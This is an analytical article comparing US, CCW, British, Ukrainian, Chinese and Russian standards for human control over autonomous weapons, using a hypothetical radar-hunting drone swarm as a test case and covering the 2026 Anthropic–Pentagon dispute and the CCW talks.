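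The US standard requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgement, but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States called the word flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every context. The paper also distinguished judgement from manual control. On this view, a commander who decides carefully where, when and why to launch a weapon has exercised judgement, even if nobody can influence the weapon afterwards.

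The CCW phrase comes from the experts' 2025 draft. By September 2026 the chair and several delegations spoke simply of "control and human judgment". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair described these as requirements for complying with the law of armed conflict, and Italy's delegate said that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. The standard therefore requires as much control as is needed to use a weapon lawfully, which may be very little when an attack is plainly lawful.

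### One swarm under each standard

Suppose an army authorises twelve drones to attack air defence radars for two hours in an area 20 kilometres square. The drones recognise one type of military radar by its signal and divide the radars among themselves. The commander knows there are about eight radars in the area, but not where they are.

Under US policy, this swarm is an autonomous weapon, because all radars of one type do not count as a specific target group. The chair of the CCW experts reached the same conclusion in September 2026. He said, according to another United Nations transcript, that a weapon that picks its own targets within a class fits the experts' description of autonomous weapons.

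The two texts may classify the swarm differently if scouts locate all eight radars and the commander orders the drones to attack only those. The US directive defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only targets that an operator has selected, so the swarm could avoid senior review. The CCW description depends on what a weapon is *capable* of doing, and the chair said that the group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose and not adopted them. The swarm would therefore probably still count as an autonomous weapon under that description.

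The standards disagree more sharply once circumstances change. In each of these cases, the commander does not know where the radars are, and jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch:

| Situation | Meaningful human control (tracking and tracing) | US policy | CCW phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The area is empty desert, and the commander understands what the drones might attack | Met | Met, after senior approval | Met |
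| A field hospital has opened beside one radar | Not met, because the drones detect only radar signals | Probably met, if the reviewers and the commander allowed for such risks | Depends on whether the commander could have foreseen it |
| The army calls off the air raid that the attack was meant to support | Not met, because the drones carry on regardless | Probably met until the two hours are up | Met, because the radars are still lawful targets |
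| Nobody understands what the drones might attack | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The standards differ most clearly in the case of the cancelled raid. The drones do nothing unlawful and stay within their area and time limits. They fail only the tracking condition, because the commander no longer has any reason to destroy the radars and the drones cannot respond to that change.

However, a cruise missile would also fail a strict tracking test if its purpose disappeared ten minutes before impact, and few people think such missiles are beyond human control. Tracking makes more sense as a matter of degree. A commander's reasons for launching a swarm are less likely to stop applying during a 15-minute flight than during a two-hour one.

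### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, makes review by senior officials its main safeguard and does not require a person to approve each strike. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and another under secretary must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them.

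Before the military fields a weapon, these officials verify, among other things, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is a greater concern for a swarm than for a single drone. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. That list does not include a change in the number of drones, although a swarm of a hundred may behave differently from a swarm of twelve.

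Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases are exempt from the review, as are those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, provided the latter weapons attack only objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The radar swarm would need the review or a waiver because it attacks rather than defends.

The directive also applies the department's ethical principles to weapons that use AI. One principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. If a swarm's communications were jammed, nobody could send it an order, so it could meet this principle only through built-in limits, such as a timer.

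### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive governs which weapons the armed forces may develop and field. A separate doctrine sets out how they choose targets. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new text. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

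These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting. They show what military planners expect but do not authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law, whatever tools they use.

The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun, which can do both autonomously, unless the department does not count such older software as AI. The reply also describes present practice, so it does not contradict the doctrine's expectations for the future.

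Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). But he said people must first be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend". This condition concerns reliability, so software that passed enough tests could meet it.

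### Whether the Pentagon has updated the directive

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. On 24 July Tan described the update as still pending. No version newer than the 2023 one appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished the update without announcing it.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. The White House wants the directive to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and wants officials to review the text every year. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet this definition even if that person approved no strikes.

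The memorandum omits the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but this is only weak evidence that the Pentagon will drop the standard, because the memorandum covers AI throughout national security and contains little about weapons. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 policy, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". But he spoke in June, before anyone outside the government could have read the update. A classified annex to the memorandum, due by the same deadline, may contain rules that the public will not see.

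### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to supply the armed forces with autonomous and robotic systems. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) also describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that lags behind technology.

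The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Vincent writes that the command needs authorisation from Congress.

According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may require legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command.

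None of these accounts suggests that the command would change who approves an autonomous weapon or a strike. The command could still affect oversight, because its mission is to build up uncrewed forces rapidly. Its planners are to develop a purchasing process that emphasises fast testing and fielding, but showing that a weapon rarely fails can take thousands of trials. If the senior reviewers are pressed to keep pace, they may approve weapons on less evidence even if the directive doesn't change.

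The US Army has ordered that systems including "autonomous fires" be fielded faster, by fiscal year 2028. It is unclear from that label whether a person would select the targets. The term could describe a launcher that drives and reloads itself or one that searches for tanks.

### Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine's stated rule requires a person to approve the final attack, which makes it stricter than any of the three standards. The radar swarm would break this rule even over an empty desert. Ukraine's tests in Crimea seem to have broken it too, and the government is reportedly considering looser restrictions. By October 2026, a former Ukrainian defence minister had launched what a C4ISRNET headline called a "Manhattan Project" for killer robots.

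The rule is also less precise than it sounds. If an operator picks a truck and the link fails 20 seconds before impact, she has approved the attack but can no longer confirm that the drone is following the same truck. A strict reading would forbid the drone to continue, while a looser one would allow it and would fit how both armies already use machine vision at the end of a flight.

Britain's written policy leaves more room for machines to choose targets. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set beforehand. Britain could therefore stop requiring a person to choose each target without changing this wording.

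A House of Lords committee was more cautious in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), urging the government to ensure human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life. The difference matters most after launch. If limits set beforehand count as control then, the radar swarm is acceptable under both views. If a person must still be able to intervene, the army would have to keep a working link to the swarm or give up the mission.

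### China and Russia

In a 2022 working paper, China proposed separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would apparently need all five features to count as unacceptable. The radar swarm has a time limit and attacks one type of object, so a ban on unacceptable weapons would not cover it. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so China could support such a ban while giving up little military capability.

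At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, China's delegate supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW. According to the United Nations transcript, he asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone but did not say whether the rules should be binding or how much control people should keep.

Russia's delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional bans or restrictions. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

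That position would be compatible with almost any amount of autonomy. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, people apparently chose the petrol station before launch and software chose the object to hit. Russia could call the choice of station its form of human control. That would not make an attack on a civilian petrol station lawful, but it shows that a state commits itself to little by accepting "human control" without agreeing on what counts.

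### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can limit the use of their products by contract. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that the armed forces would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. According to the Associated Press, Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than government policy imposes.

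Anthropic objected to what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons" on two grounds. Amodei argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for them, an objection that would lapse if testing showed otherwise. According to NDTV, the company also held that people should make the final decision to use force, and better software alone would not resolve that concern.

The Pentagon's public statements suggest that the two sides were closer than their dispute implies. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets. If so, Anthropic's condition on weapons would have ruled out little that the Pentagon was doing. However, the April doctrine describes future AI that initiates actions, so agreeing to the condition could have restricted the Pentagon's later plans.

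President Trump tried to end the use of Claude across the federal government. Hegseth also tried to have Anthropic classed as a supply chain risk, a category meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic sued, but by the beginning of October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a C4ISRNET headline. The ruling does not settle whether language models are reliable enough for weapons.

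*Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June memorandum bars companies from disabling AI models that the government has deployed. The White House text of the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions lasting at most a year.

The government has a strong case against a supplier that could switch off software in the middle of a battle, because soldiers could die and nobody elected the company to decide when they may fight. This case applies mainly to a hidden switch or a sudden withdrawal. A restriction that both sides sign beforehand gives the armed forces time to buy other software. Anthropic can fairly claim to know its model's weaknesses, but that knowledge does not give it special authority on who should make decisions in war.

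The effect of such a restriction depends on where an army would use a language model. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia recognised objects with a cheap onboard computer, and an army can build such a weapon without Claude. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would matter more if a language model assigned targets to a swarm. OpenAI reportedly set its own limit near this point when it joined the Pentagon's drone contest.

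### What the CCW experts agreed

The CCW's group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. The report contains elements of a possible international instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be binding. In the United Nations transcript, the chair lists its main contents:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons
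- a statement that the law of armed conflict applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and an explanation of how people exercise them
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, including a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

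This is more than the group had achieved before, because it covers both the weapons and the human role. But states reached consensus partly by removing text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed other omissions, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

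Both of France's gaps matter for swarms. If twelve drones lose a member and redistribute their targets, they change their plan during the mission, and it may be hard to say when this amounts to changing the mission's parameters. A software update could also turn a reviewed swarm into one that nobody has assessed.

Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) judged the draft strong enough for states to begin negotiating a binding treaty in 2027. Because of the deletions, the text that states adopted is less full than the one the ICRC assessed. The ICRC also wants to add two limits, a ban on targeting people and a restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the chair's summary of the agreed elements mentions neither. The radar swarm could satisfy both limits. A swarm sent to attack civilian trucks that an army had borrowed could not satisfy the second, because those trucks are military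 only by use.

States also disagree about what the elements commit them to. According to the United Nations transcript of the experts' session, Turkey sees no new obligations in them and opposes using them as the basis for a binding instrument. Switzerland wants such an instrument, though it would accept one that combines binding and non-binding parts.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

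Before states met in November to review the convention, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively.

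Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Russia's September statement fits this account, because its delegate rejected new restrictions and wanted the experts' group to remain a forum for discussion.

The United States objected less directly. Its delegate praised the agreed elements, including those on control and human judgement, but said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The delegate proposed a mandate of several years, with voluntary exchanges about national practice and smaller groups for legal and technical questions.

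The request for more time has some merit, since France, too, named the review of modified weapons as a gap. But states could also have resolved such details while negotiating a treaty, as Austria wanted. Its delegate argued in September that another mandate to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining disagreements. Voluntary exchanges could still be useful if states revealed how many strikes their operators review or what their drones do when a link fails, but states would be free to withhold those facts.

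The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a treaty. Supporters of binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia and South Africa oppose moving the talks, although South Africa wants negotiations to begin within the CCW. A treaty made without the main military powers would not bind them, but it could set a clear standard for the states that joined and for companies that sell weapons in those states.
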